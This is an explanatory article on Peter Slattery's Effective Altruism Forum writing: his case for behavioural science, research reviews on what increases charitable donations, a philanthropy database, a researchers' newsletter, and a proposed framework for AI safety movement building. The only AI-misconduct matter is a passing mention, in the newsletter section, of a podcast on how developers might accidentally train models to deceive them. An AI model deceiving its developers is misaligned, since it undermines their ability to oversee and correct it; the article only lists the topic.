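# Peter Slattery's Effective Altruism Forum writing on behavioural science

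## Slattery's background and his case for behavioural science

Peter Slattery is a behaviour-change researcher who has written on the Effective Altruism Forum since his years at Monash University in Australia. He wrote mostly about behavioural science at first, and later mostly about the artificial intelligence (AI) safety community. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and the EA Forum is its main public discussion site. Readers comment and vote on posts. A post's net vote score, called karma, roughly indicates how many people saw and approved of it, but is a poor guide to whether it is right.

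In Money on the Mind's *Interview with Peter Slattery*, which the behavioural science blog last updated in February 2022, Slattery said his mother gave him psychologist Robert Cialdini's book on the principles of persuasion for Christmas. He left it unread for several years because business bored him as a teenager. A master's degree focused on information systems later showed him how he could apply it, by using new communication technologies to persuade people to do good. His PhD at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) examined how websites can encourage volunteering and philanthropy. He then joined BehaviourWorks Australia, a behavioural research group at Monash. In the interview, he said he was proudest of a repeated survey of how people were responding to COVID-19, which he and his colleagues ran with the government of Victoria every three to four weeks from March 2020 to June 2021.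 Respondents completed more than 50,000 surveys, and he said the results had a lot of influence on policy.

During the same period, according to his forum profile, Slattery helped build EA groups at UNSW, in Sydney and in Ireland, led the marketing for a 2019 EA conference in Australia, and worked on a course about EA at the University of Queensland. He also co-founded Ready Research, a behavioural research group, and started a newsletter for behavioural researchers in EA. By December 2023 he was advertising jobs at MIT FutureTech, a research lab where he later led the AI Risk Repository.

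### From knowing to doing

Behavioural science is the study of why people act as they do and what changes their behaviour. It borrows from psychology, economics and sociology, and covers habits and social pressure as well as conscious choice.

Charitable giving shows what behavioural science is for. In a review of the psychology of giving, Caviola, Schubert and Greene (2021) wrote that the most effective charities are hundreds of times as effective as typical ones, and that few donors make effectiveness a priority. Even if the ratio were only one hundred, a donor who moved $10 from a typical charity to a top one would do as much extra good as by giving another $990 to the typical one. Economists and doctors can measure that ratio, but why donors ignore it is a behavioural question. The review offers two kinds of explanation. Many donors treat giving as a matter of personal preference, so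 they follow their feelings. Others want to be effective but hold mistaken beliefs about charities or reason badly about them. The remedy depends on the cause. A published ranking of charities might well help someone with a mistaken belief, but it will probably do nothing for a man who gives to the hospice that cared for his father.

*The Role of Behavioural Science in Effective Altruism* (Grundy, 2023), a forum post based on a conference talk, turned this into a general picture of where the field fits. Emily Grundy opened by asking readers to imagine a world with complete knowledge, including a perfect ranking of every charity, flawless safety protocols for biology labs and a settled account of which beings can feel pleasure and pain. None of it would help anyone if nobody donated, followed the protocols or treated those beings differently. She then sketched a theory of change for EA in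 which knowledge leads to action and action leads to impact. Behavioural science belongs at the action step, which concerns how to get people to use that knowledge.

Grundy also separated three audiences. The public can give to charity or eat fewer animal products. Critical actors, as she called them, are people with rare skills or influential positions, such as those who can shape the governance of AI. The EA community itself has to attract people and keep them motivated. A method that works on one audience may fail on another, and one audience can need several methods. In her example, some laboratory staff break the safety rules because they don't know them, some because they forget and some because they don't care. A training video helps the first group but may do little for the others.

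### The comment to Haydn Belfield

Slattery made his general case for behavioural science in a comment on *How Could AI Governance Go Wrong?*, the edited transcript of a talk. Haydn Belfield, a research associate at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, had posted it on 26 May 2022. AI governance here means the norms, laws, policies and institutions that steer how people develop and use AI. Belfield sorted the dangers into accidents, deliberate misuse, and structural risks, which arise when several systems or states interact badly even though nobody intends harm. Slattery thanked him, asked how far behavioural science and "systems thinking/change" mattered for the subject, and then gave his own view.

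Slattery started from the premise that "nearly all outcomes that EA cares about" depend on the behaviour and decisions of individuals and groups. He mentioned careers, donations and advocacy. A rule requiring companies to test an AI model before release also depends on people's behaviour, since legislators have to pass it, engineers have to run the tests properly, and an executive has to act on a bad result. Slattery also argued that social norms and laws affect what people think and do, and that people can change these norms and laws. He concluded that it is important to learn what people think and do, why, and how to change it, and to learn the same about the norms and laws around them.

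Slattery had seen behavioural work on climate change and expected AI governance to need something similar, but he said he did not know whether people in the field agreed or what they had already done. He asked for thoughts, literature and people to talk to.

He got two substantial answers. One, in *All of tamgent's Comments + Replies*, came from the forum user tamgent, a software engineer who had moved into technology policy. tamgent thought behavioural science useful, especially for designing the interfaces between people and computers, and described work on recommender systems, the software that picks which videos or posts a user sees next. Such a system can serve its users badly because the company's goals differ from theirs, or because human preferences are complex and hard to learn. tamgent also reported that when a user clicks on something, it is very hard to tell outside a laboratory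 how much the algorithm contributed and how much came from the "choice architecture", the way the screen presents the options.

Belfield gave the other answer, which he addressed to both of them. He said he was not very familiar with behavioural science but that it seemed very important. He thought most of the effort so far had gone into shifting norms at the top AI labs, for example over when to publish research and release models. He treated recommender systems as one case of a wider worry and added autonomous weapons, where campaigners and diplomats argue over "meaningful human control". Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, underlies that worry. Belfield extended the point to nuclear weapons, noting that Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, disbelieved a computer warning of an attack during the Cold War, but that a later officer might trust a machine-learning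 system more. He also pointed Slattery to Jess Whittlestone, who had a PhD in behavioural science and led AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

Both people who replied agreed with him, which is weak evidence about the field. Few readers seem to have followed the exchange. On the EA Forum's *AI governance* topic page, the talk has 40 points and seven comments, while an essay Belfield had posted a week earlier has 489 points and 44 comments. The replies turned up scattered examples of existing work and one well-placed person, but no research programme. This fits Carter Allen's claim in a forum post two years later, *A Research Agenda for Psychology and AI* (2024), that "very few people have thought rigorously" about how psychology could inform the course of AI or humanity's response to it. Allen was not answering Slattery, but he listed the kind of work Slattery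 had asked about, such as predicting where public opinion will hold back AI safety.

### Does the conclusion follow?

Even if Slattery is right that the results of nearly every plan depend on behaviour, a funder could not conclude from this that behavioural research is the best use of the next grant. That depends on how much a study would add to what practitioners already know, whether anyone could use the finding to change behaviour, and how much others are already spending on the question. The premise is also too broad to help a funder choose between topics, since it applies equally to behavioural research on malaria nets and on nuclear war.

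An exchange under Grundy's post shows how broadly the premise can be applied. A commenter with thirty years in African development projects described a strategy that he thought needed little behaviour change. He would not try to change donors' moral philosophy, but would win their support through trust and visible commitment, and focus on projects that return $100 of benefit for each $1 given, though he reckoned he had reached only about $20. Grundy replied that behaviour was still central to his plan, because he had to get people to give, and because a charity improves only when its staff are motivated and able to improve it. She was right, but if even a plan designed to avoid changing people counts as behaviour change, a funder learns very little about a plan from hearing that it works through behaviour.

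Slattery's argument also needs a premise about how easy behaviour is to change. He had offered one a few months earlier in his Money on the Mind interview, where he predicted that behavioural science would spread over the next ten years as more people realised that behaviour is "immediately proximal to outcomes that they care about" and among the easiest things to measure and change. He did not argue for this. It looks plausible for giving, because a website records every donation, and with thousands of visitors a researcher can show different pages to different people at random and compare what they give. It looks much less plausible for the critical actors on whom AI governance depends, such as the heads of AI companies, because they are few, they decide in private, and researchers cannot run randomised experiments on them. Researchers can still use interviews and case studies, but these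 give weaker evidence about what would change a decision.

In the same interview he remarked that almost everyone has to assess and change other people's behaviour, so "we are nearly all behavioural scientists" of a sort. Behavioural research therefore has to improve on what people can already do without it. Lobbyists, managers and trade unionists were changing behaviour long before anyone studied it formally. In his talk, Belfield gives the example of Google employees who used the high demand for AI talent as leverage when they protested against a military project and a censored search engine for China. Slattery seems to have accepted this standard, since he expected his field to start rewarding demonstrated results over knowledge of theory.

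A sharper objection, raised in a forum discussion that did not involve Slattery, concerns which science to use. The Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre that closed in July 2025, had published new research agendas, including the *Psychology and Behavioral Science Research Agenda* (2024). In announcing them, the institute stated that critical decisions about AI, pandemic preparedness and nuclear conflict "depend on human psychology". A commenter was surprised by this and argued that most of the variation in such decisions comes from institutions, culture, politics and economics. He said that what a society does emerges from the interaction of billions of people, so nobody can infer it from individual minds. To understand these decisions, he would hire historians, political scientists and economists along with social psychologists, and psychology and behavioural science might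 be 5–20% of the effort. He added that EA undervalues the social sciences other than economics, and guessed that with more people trained in them, the movement would not have started so late on AI governance.

Lucius Caviola, the first author of the 2021 review on giving, answered for the psychologists. He agreed that social and institutional contexts matter and said that his research, as social psychology, takes them into account. But he still considered values, beliefs and judgments essential, because they shape how people deal with institutions, respond to norms and reach decisions together. He cited work on how warning about a risk to society can endanger the reputation of the person who warns. This example supports his case well, because an institution can only act on warnings that somebody is willing to give. He also granted that psychology was "only one angle". The commenter, who had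 called himself a big fan of the research, thought their views were fairly close.

The 5–20% figure was an offhand guess about the make-up of an ideal team. The best next hire also depends on the current make-up. If psychologists made up 1% of the people studying these decisions and ought to make up 10%, the next post should go to a psychologist, even on the critic's own figures. Neither side estimated the current share.

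The strength of the objection to Slattery's case depends on what he meant by behavioural science. If he meant the psychology of individual choice, the objection is strong, because the remedies in Belfield's talk were largely institutional: antitrust law, regulation, arms control and cooperation between companies. But Slattery had also asked about changing systems, and he counted norms and laws among the things to understand and change, so he was closer to the critic's position than the institute's announcement was. Alexander Saeri, one of his colleagues at Monash, took a similarly wide view in a poster on behaviour science and AI. Saeri's four "behavioural lenses" include biases and habits, but also the question of who wins and who loses, which he illustrated with companies and states in a race to the bottom. Political scientists and economists already study that question, and a behavioural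 researcher who takes it up will need their methods.

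## Research on giving and a newsletter for researchers, 2020 to 2024

Slattery's first research project on the forum was about giving. According to a profile of Saeri in the EA Behavioral Science Newsletter (2022), Saeri, Slattery and the psychologist Michael Noetel founded Ready Research as a volunteer group in 2019. Its original name was the Rapid Effective Action Development Initiative, or READI. The group began by asking which fundraising techniques get people to donate more. Marketing researchers, economists and psychologists had already run hundreds of experiments on this, so the group wrote a review of reviews, which combines the findings of existing literature reviews instead of individual experiments.

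### What gets people to give

By the end of August 2020 the group had posted READI's short summary, *What works to promote charitable donations?*, on the forum. It covered 14 reviews, which drew on 985 primary studies and donations from 1,510,996 people, and listed 35 effects. The evidence supported telling donors that a gift is tax-deductible, telling them that even a small gift helps, and describing what a gift does for someone in need. It did not support asking for a large sum and then a smaller one ("door-in-the-face"), or putting up pictures of watching eyes. Charities also seemed to have little reason to play down their government funding for fear that donors would feel unneeded. Donors gave less when an appeal stressed how many people were in need, and richer participants gave less in contrived experiments.

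READI found few field trials, in which charities test a technique on real donors. It also found little research on how to persuade people to choose effective charities. That is a serious gap for effective altruists, because even a charity that achieves very little can use a technique that raises donations.

The journal version, *What Works to Increase Charitable Donations?* (Saeri, Slattery and colleagues, 2022), appeared two years later. It drew on a repeat literature search in March 2021 and covered 21 reviews, which included 1,339 studies and more than 2.1 million people. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the average technique had an effect of 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.12. Squaring 0.08 gives 0.0064, so exposure to a given technique explains less than 1% of the variation in giving. In Ready Research's *Research summary what works to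 promote charitable donations*, the group explained to fundraisers that this meant a charity that picked a technique at random could expect one person in 21 to give more or become a donor.

The later version dropped the 2020 recommendation to tell people that small gifts help. The link between wealth and stinginess became doubtful, since the largest analysis found no link and a smaller one found only that people with more money gave a lower share of it. Some techniques that the 2020 summary had not mentioned now looked effective. People gave more after seeing others donate (0.22) and when others could see them (0.15). They also gave more when asked for an unusual amount such as 17 cents, apparently because they stopped to wonder why, but no experiment had tested requests above about $3. The evidence still supported tax deductions, with each dollar of deduction bringing in another $1.44 of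 donations, although most of the studies were American. Better-designed studies were more likely to find that government funding displaces private gifts, so the earlier reassurance to charities now looks a little weaker.

The forum summary lists donation matching, where a sponsor adds to each gift, in its table of things that "didn't work". The estimate for matching was 0.08, the same as the average for all techniques, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.17. This evidence leaves matching unproven, but a fundraiser who reads the table will probably conclude that it doesn't work.

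Saeri and colleagues rated their certainty about every effect as low. Many techniques had been tested only in laboratories or in experiments with less than $10 at stake, and many of the reviews had ignored publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. The team advised charities to describe a single, identifiable beneficiary, but in the five experiments of *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (2024), identifying victims strengthened people's feelings without increasing their donations. Donations did increase with "unit asking", in which the fundraiser first asks what a donor would give to help one child and then what they would give to help the whole group. Before that study appeared, Zoé Roy-Stang had called the team's paper her most important source in a forum report, *Most efficient message framing to promote charitable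 giving*, and had listed framing a donation as benefiting an individual first among its findings.

Emily Grundy led a companion review of reviews on what changes people's consumption of animal products. READI screened 11,989 papers and kept 18 reviews. Few of these gave effect sizes, so the team counted the direction of each result instead. Ten of 11 estimates suggested that information about the environmental impact of meat reduces how much of it people eat.

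Ready Research twice announced that its next project would probably deal with decision-making in institutions, a topic closer to what critics of individual psychology have asked for. Slattery's forum posts from January 2023 to May 2025 include no results from such a project.

### Do small gifts add up?

READI had noted that a phrase like "even a penny will help" gets more people to give, but that each of them gives less. This was a weak point in the advice about small gifts, and a reader named Michael asked under the 2020 summary what the net effect on total donations was.

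In reply he got a passage from one of the underlying reviews, by Bolkan and Rains (2017). They used 18 comparisons from American studies, with 2,054 participants in all. For each comparison they calculated how much fundraisers collected with and without the phrase, adjusting for unequal numbers of people. The totals averaged 49.07 with the phrase and 46.04 without. The difference was not significant (paired t-test, t = 0.41, p = .69).

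A paired t-test takes the difference within each comparison, averages the 18 differences, and checks whether that average is large relative to how much the differences vary. Here the average was 3.03, and a t of 0.41 implies a standard error of about 7.4. The p-value means that if the phrase made no difference on average, researchers would still see a gap at least this big about 69% of the time. The data are therefore no reason to think that the phrase raises more money.

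The results are not good evidence that the phrase doesn't raise donations, either. The same figures give a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about −13 to +19, which is between a loss of about 27% and a gain of about 40% on the 46.04 that fundraisers collected without the phrase. Most charities would welcome a 10% gain, but this test would almost certainly have missed one. The true gain would have had to be nearly 50% for the test to have an 80% chance of producing a significant result.

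The method also has problems. It gives each comparison equal weight, however many people took part. The standard deviations, 49.68 and 57.01, are larger than the averages, so a few comparisons with very large totals could explain the result. The test also leaves out later donations, and a charity might reasonably accept smaller gifts today from people who will give again next year.

Saeri and colleagues reported the same result in 2022 as an effect of 0.03 on total revenue, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.07. This looks much more precise, probably too precise, because an interval that narrow would fit data from 2,054 separate donors, and Bolkan and Rains had only 18 pairs of totals. The evidence for the two halves of the trade-off is stronger. The effect on whether people give was 0.22, from 34 comparisons, and the effect on the size of the gift was −0.23, from 11. A charity therefore has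 some reason to use the phrase if it wants many new donors, but not yet if it needs money this month.

### The philanthropy database

In 2021 Slattery tried to get more use out of the donations project by turning its references into a public database, since reviews go out of date and few fundraisers read journals. READI (2021) released a prototype in September with over 900 papers, and the database had just under 1,000 records when he wrote *Announcing and seeking feedback on the READI philanthropy database project* (2021). Nearly all came from the review, his own files and a collection built by the economist David Reinstein. Slattery estimated that a database like this would have saved him between 20 and more than 200 hours at the start of his PhD.

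He planned to publicise it for three months, compare the results with set thresholds for visits, downloads and supportive comments, and then decide whether to put in more time. This is a sensible way to run a side project, but the post left the thresholds as "x", so nobody else could judge whether the trial had passed. If the trial went well, he wanted to tag every paper by topic and add a "living review", a summary of the evidence that someone would update regularly, perhaps once a year. He expected fundraisers to get the findings from short social media posts rather than the database file. The posts would cover questions such as whether donors give more often when they can choose the recipient.

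Slattery published the feedback he received, with most names removed. One researcher doubted the focus on increasing donations in general. The researcher argued that if there was little research on shifting donations to effective charities, Slattery should do some, and that this might achieve more than synthesising existing research. Another asked whether the project overlapped with a much larger effort by the philanthropy scholars René Bekkers and Pamala Wiepking to collect studies on all aspects of giving.

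Slattery preferred the wider scope because he thought that there was little research on effective giving to collect, that much of the general research applies to it, and that anyone writing about effective giving has to cite the general work. He also hoped that a broad database would attract a bigger audience, some of whom might become interested in effective charities. A third researcher mostly agreed with him, but thought there was useful work on effective giving "buried in the file drawer and in appendices" that someone should dig out.

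The database's value depends heavily on who uses it. Suppose it helps a typical charity raise 10% more. If the best charities are a hundred times as effective, persuading donors to move one-thousandth of the typical charity's income to one of them would do about as much extra good. The first researcher was therefore right about typical charities, which make up most of the large general audience that Slattery hoped for. But for a charity that is already highly effective, a 10% rise does a hundred times as much good, and general fundraising research is just what it needs.

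Later work also supports running new experiments, because a synthesis of older studies can't cover methods nobody has tried. Lucius Caviola and Joshua Greene were the first to give donors the option of splitting a gift between their favourite charity and a highly effective one. According to their abstract, which the EA Behavioral Science Newsletter carried in March 2023, this raised effective donations by 76%, and matching funds that grew as donors gave more to the effective charity added another 55%.

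The trial had modest results. A board member of The Life You Can Save, which promotes effective charities, called the social media posts very helpful, and the director of High Impact Athletes rated both the posts and the database as very useful. The director of another effective charity would not use the database personally but might pass it to a researcher. Slattery finished his series of posts and signed up 25 decision makers for a single newsletter the following year, to test whether the benefits justified the effort. He was also considering merging the work into something larger. Because the 25 subscribers controlled budgets, they could matter more than a much larger casual audience, but their sign-ups showed only that they were interested.

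Around the same time, Reinstein was organising the EA Market Testing Team, a group of researchers and practitioners who wanted to test how EA organisations present themselves. Slattery had no time to join, but he left a long comment suggesting ways to fill the gap in field trials. He suggested that several organisations seeking donations could make the same change to their websites, show it to a portion of visitors, and compare the results. Other teams could retest laboratory findings on real donors, starting with a study in which giving people more choice seemed to lower donations. He also proposed asking effective altruists and the general public the same questions to learn which arguments persuade each group.

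He advised starting with one small, easy project and building elaborate systems only after enough researchers had shown they would take part. He thought the hard part would be coordinating so many collaborators. The team replied that shared website tests were very much what it had in mind. According to the EA Market Testing Team's *Introduction & explanation*, the team has been inactive since about August 2023, and Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to effective charities, has taken over some of its work.

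### The newsletter

Slattery's longest-running behavioural project on the forum was a newsletter. He produced the second edition with Caviola and two others, listed in the EA Behavioral Science Newsletter announcement as SamAmanda and Vael. He credited Caviola, Spencer Greenberg and Joshua Lewis with earlier work to build a community of behavioural researchers in EA. Each edition collected new papers, forum posts, podcasts, funding, jobs and events. Slattery (2021) announced the third edition on 1 December in *EA Behavioral Science Newsletter #3 released*. That edition had seventeen publications and seven preprints and articles. Most editions also profiled a researcher, who could say what help or collaborators they wanted.

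Slattery gave the number of subscribers when he announced the fifth, sixth, seventh, eighth and ninth editions:

| Edition | Posted on the forum | Subscribers | Karma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 June 2022 | about 450 | 16 |
| 6 | 3 September 2022 | 555 | 18 |
| 7 | December 2022 | 731 | – |
| 8 | 8 March 2023 | 850 | 13 |
| 9 | 29 June 2023 | 969 | 22 |
| 10 | 13 September 2023 | – | 6 |
| 11 | 8 February 2024 | – | 7 |

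The list more than doubled in thirteen months, gaining about forty people a month and growing fastest in the autumn of 2022. The audience is respectable for so narrow a subject. But a subscriber count includes people who have stopped reading, so the average open rate, which the ninth edition reported as 57%, is more informative. It implies that about 550 people opened a typical issue. The true number is probably lower, because some mail programs load messages automatically, which counts as opening them.

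The same editions did poorly on the forum. The last four announcements drew no comments, while a question that Slattery posted in January 2023, about how to record one's indirect effects on other people, got 47 karma and six comments. But subscribers already had the newsletter in their inboxes and had no reason to vote for it on the forum, and a list of links gives people little to argue about. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that the newsletter was failing, and the open rate is also weak evidence that it was working. Its purpose was to connect researchers, so the best evidence would be collaborations, grants or jobs that it led to, and the announcements include no figures for those.

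### How AI came in

The early editions dealt mostly with giving, moral judgment and meat. At first, they covered AI as something people might owe moral duties to. The September 2022 edition included a survey of 300 Americans on what predicts their moral consideration of AI systems. The December edition's profile of Saeri introduced AI governance. Alongside his job at Monash, Saeri had been learning about the field and making contacts in it. He wanted to know what people in the field could learn from existing work on how societies adopt new technology and how governments make policy under uncertainty.

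Saeri argued that advanced AI will bring large opportunities and risks, that people should therefore try to improve the decisions and behaviour that surround it, and that behavioural science has methods for doing so. Few of the newsletter's readers would have disputed the first two claims. The argument depends on the third, which leaves open whether those methods improve on what people already do without them. Saeri seems to have seen that it needed support, because he linked to a draft forum post with a worked example and asked for comments. He also offered help with surveys and with scaling up behaviour change programmes, both of which he had done in his day job.

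By June 2023 AI risk had become a regular subject in the newsletter. The ninth edition listed a survey of experts on safety practices at AI companies, a study of tweets about AI safety, a forum post on whether news coverage was making people more aware of the danger, and a podcast on how developers might accidentally train models to deceive them. Slattery was also turning to AI safety in his own writing, and had published a series on building up the AI safety community that spring.

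He was also handing the newsletter over. Four people had created the second edition, and Slattery and a changing set of helpers produced later ones. In the eighth edition, in March 2023, he announced that the newsletter would become a sister publication of Habit Weekly, one of the largest behavioural science newsletters, and advertised for a volunteer project manager. Timothy Caballero got the role in June, when the team also shortened the format in response to feedback. Caballero and Slattery (2023), in *The EA Behavioral Science Newsletter #10 (September 2023)*, asked readers what they thought of Caballero's first edition, and nobody commented on the forum.

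The eleventh edition was dated December 2023 but was posted to the forum on 8 February 2024. It included Grundy's post on the role of behavioural science, a review of the moral psychology of AI, and a study of how much priority ordinary people give to preventing human extinction. The team said in the EA Behavioral Science Newsletter (2023) announcement that it was already preparing a March edition, and asked for papers to include. Slattery's list of forum posts runs to May 2025 but includes no twelfth edition, and his profile there now describes him as the newsletter's founder and former lead.

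## The proposal for AI safety movement building, 2022 to 2023

In November 2022, while still editing the newsletter, Slattery began a three-part series on the AI safety community, the people working to prevent an AI-related catastrophe. He was considering a job in movement building, by which he meant work that helps this community succeed, such as recruitment, operations, surveys and explaining research. He said on the series page, *A proposed approach for AI safety movement building*, that he had asked many people what movement builders should do, but their vocabulary and priorities varied so much that he struggled to combine the answers. He wanted a framework like the one effective altruists use to compare causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness, so he decided to write the series before taking a role.

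Slattery wrote each part "as a non-expert" who wanted feedback and was not trying to persuade anyone. A grant from the FTX Regranting Program had paid for the early work. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the programme, went bankrupt two weeks before the first part appeared, and he no longer knew whether he would use the money. He ended the post by asking whether anyone would promise to reimburse him if he had to pay it back.

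### Four work groups

Slattery had meant to open with his theory of change, but readers of a draft pictured the community differently from him. *Part 1*, posted on 25 November 2022, therefore describes the community as four overlapping groups and compares each to part of the US government. For each group, he gave a sample question about interpretability, research into how AI models arrive at their outputs.

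| Group | Focus | Question about interpretability | Government counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Overall plans for avoiding catastrophe | How should funders distribute money for it? | Executive branch |
| Governance | How people and institutions make decisions about AI | What is the best policy in a specific setting? | Department of State |
| Technical | Understanding AI systems and developing better ones | How can researchers improve it? | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency |
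| Movement building | The AI safety community itself | What does the community need to do it better? | A human resources agency |

The reader Jonathan Claybrough asked why it was useful to separate governance from strategy, since people in governance already thought about the overall strategy and its details. He divided AI safety into governance, alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and field-building, and saw no reason in the post to change his mind. Slattery replied that he was describing how things were, not how they should be, and that many people worked in more than one group. He still found the distinction useful because some strategy work isn't governance. His examples were the question "What is happening in areas relevant to AI?" and forecasts based on "biological anchors", which estimate when powerful AI will arrive by comparing the computing it needs with what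 brains and evolution have used.

The first example is weak because Slattery had listed nearly the same question under all four groups. The forecasting example is better. A movement builder also has a practical reason to keep the groups apart, which Slattery didn't mention. A forecaster and an export control specialist have different skills, so a recruiter would look for them in different places.

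Another commenter noticed that the government analogy puts strategy in charge, and asked whether people in governance should defer to people in strategy. Slattery said this "sounds a bit strong". He suspected that people in governance would like to hear from strategists and movement builders which research agendas the community supported and where the main disagreements lay, but he had no settled view of how the groups should relate. The analogy fails on this point because nobody in AI safety can give the others orders the way a president can give orders to the State Department.

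A third reader, who was new to movement building, asked how Slattery's view differed from other people's. Slattery admitted that he had no good answer. He expected to rely on a few experts or a community survey to understand strategy, much as a recruiter at a technology company asks a contact what the company needs.

### Three outcomes

In Part 2, published on 15 December, Slattery compared movement builders to a recruitment and operations team. He said they would have succeeded once the community was confident that all the people best placed to help were doing so, with as little wasted effort as possible. He divided progress towards this into three outcomes and illustrated each with an example involving a government.

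- **Contributors** are the individuals who make positive contributions to AI safety. In a government they are the civil servants and supporting staff. A team could survey department heads on whether they have the staff they need, and ask potential recruits whether they know about the jobs.
- **Contributions** are what those people put in, which depends on their hours and how well they work. The team could ask civil servants whether bad equipment or poor mental health is holding them back, and track sick leave and completed projects.
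- **Coordination** is how well the contributions fit together to achieve what the government wants. The team could test whether the heads of similar departments understand each other's goals and whether staff know the main directives.

Slattery considered merging contributions and coordination into "productivity" but kept them separate. He feared that readers would otherwise think only about whether a researcher was healthy and had a good computer, and overlook whether the researcher had suitable mentors and collaborators and understood how the work was supposed to help.

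Coordination is the hardest of the three to measure, because the government example assumes that the government has clear goals. If two AI safety teams pursue incompatible research agendas, they may be coordinating badly, or the community may be sensibly trying both because nobody knows which will work. A survey of how well the teams understand each other would help, but it couldn't show which explanation is right.

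Slattery cautioned that more people giving more time in a more coordinated way will reduce the risk only if the community and its groups have good strategies. The framework therefore leaves out what matters most, the quality of those strategies. A movement builder could do well on all three outcomes while steering talented people into research that achieves nothing, or that makes AI more capable before anyone knows how to control it.

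### Why people hesitate to help

Part 3, posted on 22 March 2023, begins with a behavioural problem. Potential movement builders hear that the community badly needs more people, but also that doing movement building poorly is risky. They want to know which projects suit them, what skills they need, and whether anyone would fund them if they left their jobs. Credible people give them opposite answers. The discussion is scattered over Facebook, Twitter, Slack, private conversations and three forums, and critics often express a general unease without saying which projects they object to. Slattery thought many potential helpers therefore chose work with clearer steps, such as direct research or their existing jobs.

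He argued that the shortage of movement builders reduces all three outcomes. Fewer outsiders hear the arguments or find a way in. Researchers know too little about each other's work and repeat old ideas. Nobody has the job of finding out what the community thinks and explaining it to people inside and outside it. As a first remedy, he proposed a shared language, a set of concepts that everyone uses the same way. He hoped it would lead to a shared understanding of "who needs to do what, when and why".

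Uncertainty plausibly puts people off, but Slattery relied mainly on his own experience and conversations, and other explanations fit too. He worried that if he left a university post to become a full-time movement builder, his professional contacts would find the move strange or even cultish, and that it would hurt his chances of getting other work later. A better vocabulary would do little to address those worries. Entry has also stayed hard for experienced professionals. A later forum post, *New talent is coming to AI safety*, reports that 13 people with an average of 15 years' professional experience described entering the field as the most complicated career transition they had undertaken. Their accounts confirm the difficulty, but 13 interviews can't show how many others gave up, or why.

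Emily Grundy had described a different obstacle two months earlier in the forum post "Why people want to work on AI safety (but don't)", on which Slattery gave feedback. She accepted that the work was important and urgent and wished she wanted to do it, but her reaction was "eugh". An introductory course helped her work out why. She couldn't picture a world with advanced AI, she didn't know how much technical skill she would need, and the jargon made her wonder whether she was stupid or the explanations were bad. She suggested telling more concrete stories. For instance, a speaker could describe a clinic that buys a diagnosis program, which gradually takes over the rest of the doctor's work, instead of starting with the claim that AI may replace doctors.

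Slattery and Grundy agree about the second barrier. She asked for a list of AI safety careers sorted by the technical skill they require, and he wanted to find out which skills organisations needed. One commenter doubted that anyone could make her list yet, because the field had so few established careers. Her other barriers come before the ones he addresses. His framework is for people who already want to help but don't know how, so it would have done little for Grundy, who lacked the motivation. Another commenter named impostor syndrome and poor personal fit as the main blockers. Clearer priorities might help with fit but probably not with impostor syndrome.

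### Projects and fractional movement building

In Slattery's account, movement builders help to start, sustain and scale projects, mostly by finding people with the right skills or supplying those skills themselves. A movement builder might start a project by encouraging a computer science graduate to do independent research and finding them a mentor, sustain it by supporting the graduate over several years, and scale an organisation by recruiting more researchers.

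Many of the necessary skills have nothing to do with machine learning. An eight-week training course needs technical teachers, but also people to plan it, market it, run its website, manage the money and measure whether it worked. Slattery argued that non-technical people are easier to find and don't have to give up technical research to do this work. They can also save researchers time. A researcher may be happy to speak at a conference but not want to search for conferences, contact the organisers, rework the slides and arrange the travel. He believed technical research was the community's biggest bottleneck, so he advised most non-technical movement builders to support it as much as they productively could.

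His most distinctive proposal was fractional movement building, in which people spend part of their working time on movement building while holding another role. He suggested about 10% for technical experts, who could mentor or meet researchers at conferences, and 25–75% for people with only a year or two of experience in machine learning. A social scientist might keep a university job for half the week. On the series page, he had imagined that people doing direct work would receive funding for this time. In Part 3, he pointed out that employers already pay for much of it, which would help while money was short.

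This part of the series draws most on behavioural science. Slattery expected people to trust a lecturer or a working researcher more than a full-time "movement builder" from an organisation they had never heard of. He also thought that people are more comfortable recommending a career they have chosen themselves, and that many more can spare a tenth of their time than can change jobs. Researchers could test these claims about trusted messengers and ease of participation, along with his account of what deters helpers. His advice on projects, staffing and the division of labour is ordinary organisational advice. The distinction between behavioural and organisational advice isn't sharp, and the behavioural claims in Part 3 rest on examples, not experiments.

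The 10% figure looks reasonable if experts attract good people. Over ten years, an expert who spends 10% of their time on movement building gives up one year of research. If this brings in one person who would not otherwise have come, and who then does five years of equally good work, the community gains five years of research in exchange for one. But if the recruit is only a fifth as productive, the community just breaks even, and it loses research time overall once the time others spend supervising the recruit is included. The benefit also comes late, which matters to anyone who expects dangerous AI soon.

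The argument about trust also has a weakness. Students may listen to a lecturer because they see a teacher and not a recruiter. If they learned that recruiting for AI safety took up a fifth of the lecturer's time, some would probably trust the lecturer less, and the university might object to paying for that time.

Slattery warned that movement builders could damage the reputation of EA or AI safety, speed up research that makes AI more capable, or take a post that someone better would have filled. He thought marketing, advocacy and entrepreneurship were especially risky. To reduce these risks, he suggested checking early whether a project is useful by talking to senior people, running a trial or applying for funding, though he acknowledged that a trial might not reveal every harm. Senior people's approval is also an unreliable check, because by his own account credible members of the community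 disagree about which projects are good, so anyone who asks enough of them will eventually find one who approves.

### Panels and surveys

To find out what the community wanted, Slattery proposed standing panels for its different sectors. Panel members would agree to be contacted for paid surveys, interviews and focus groups, and researchers would regularly ask them which projects and skills they valued most. When the answers differed, the researchers would look for the cause, arrange debates between organisations, and collect predictions they could test later.

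He gave examples of how people might use the results. If 75% of a sample were optimistic about one kind of training course and only 20% about a certain talent search, funders could adjust. If technical organisations expected to hire 100 engineers with a particular skill in the next year, universities' AI safety groups could train them. And if 30% thought a project might do net harm and explained why, its organisers could add a pilot or a supervisory team and ask again. The third example is the most useful because respondents give reasons as well as a score. From a percentage alone, a funder would learn only what is popular, which is a poor guide if most of the panel is wrong.

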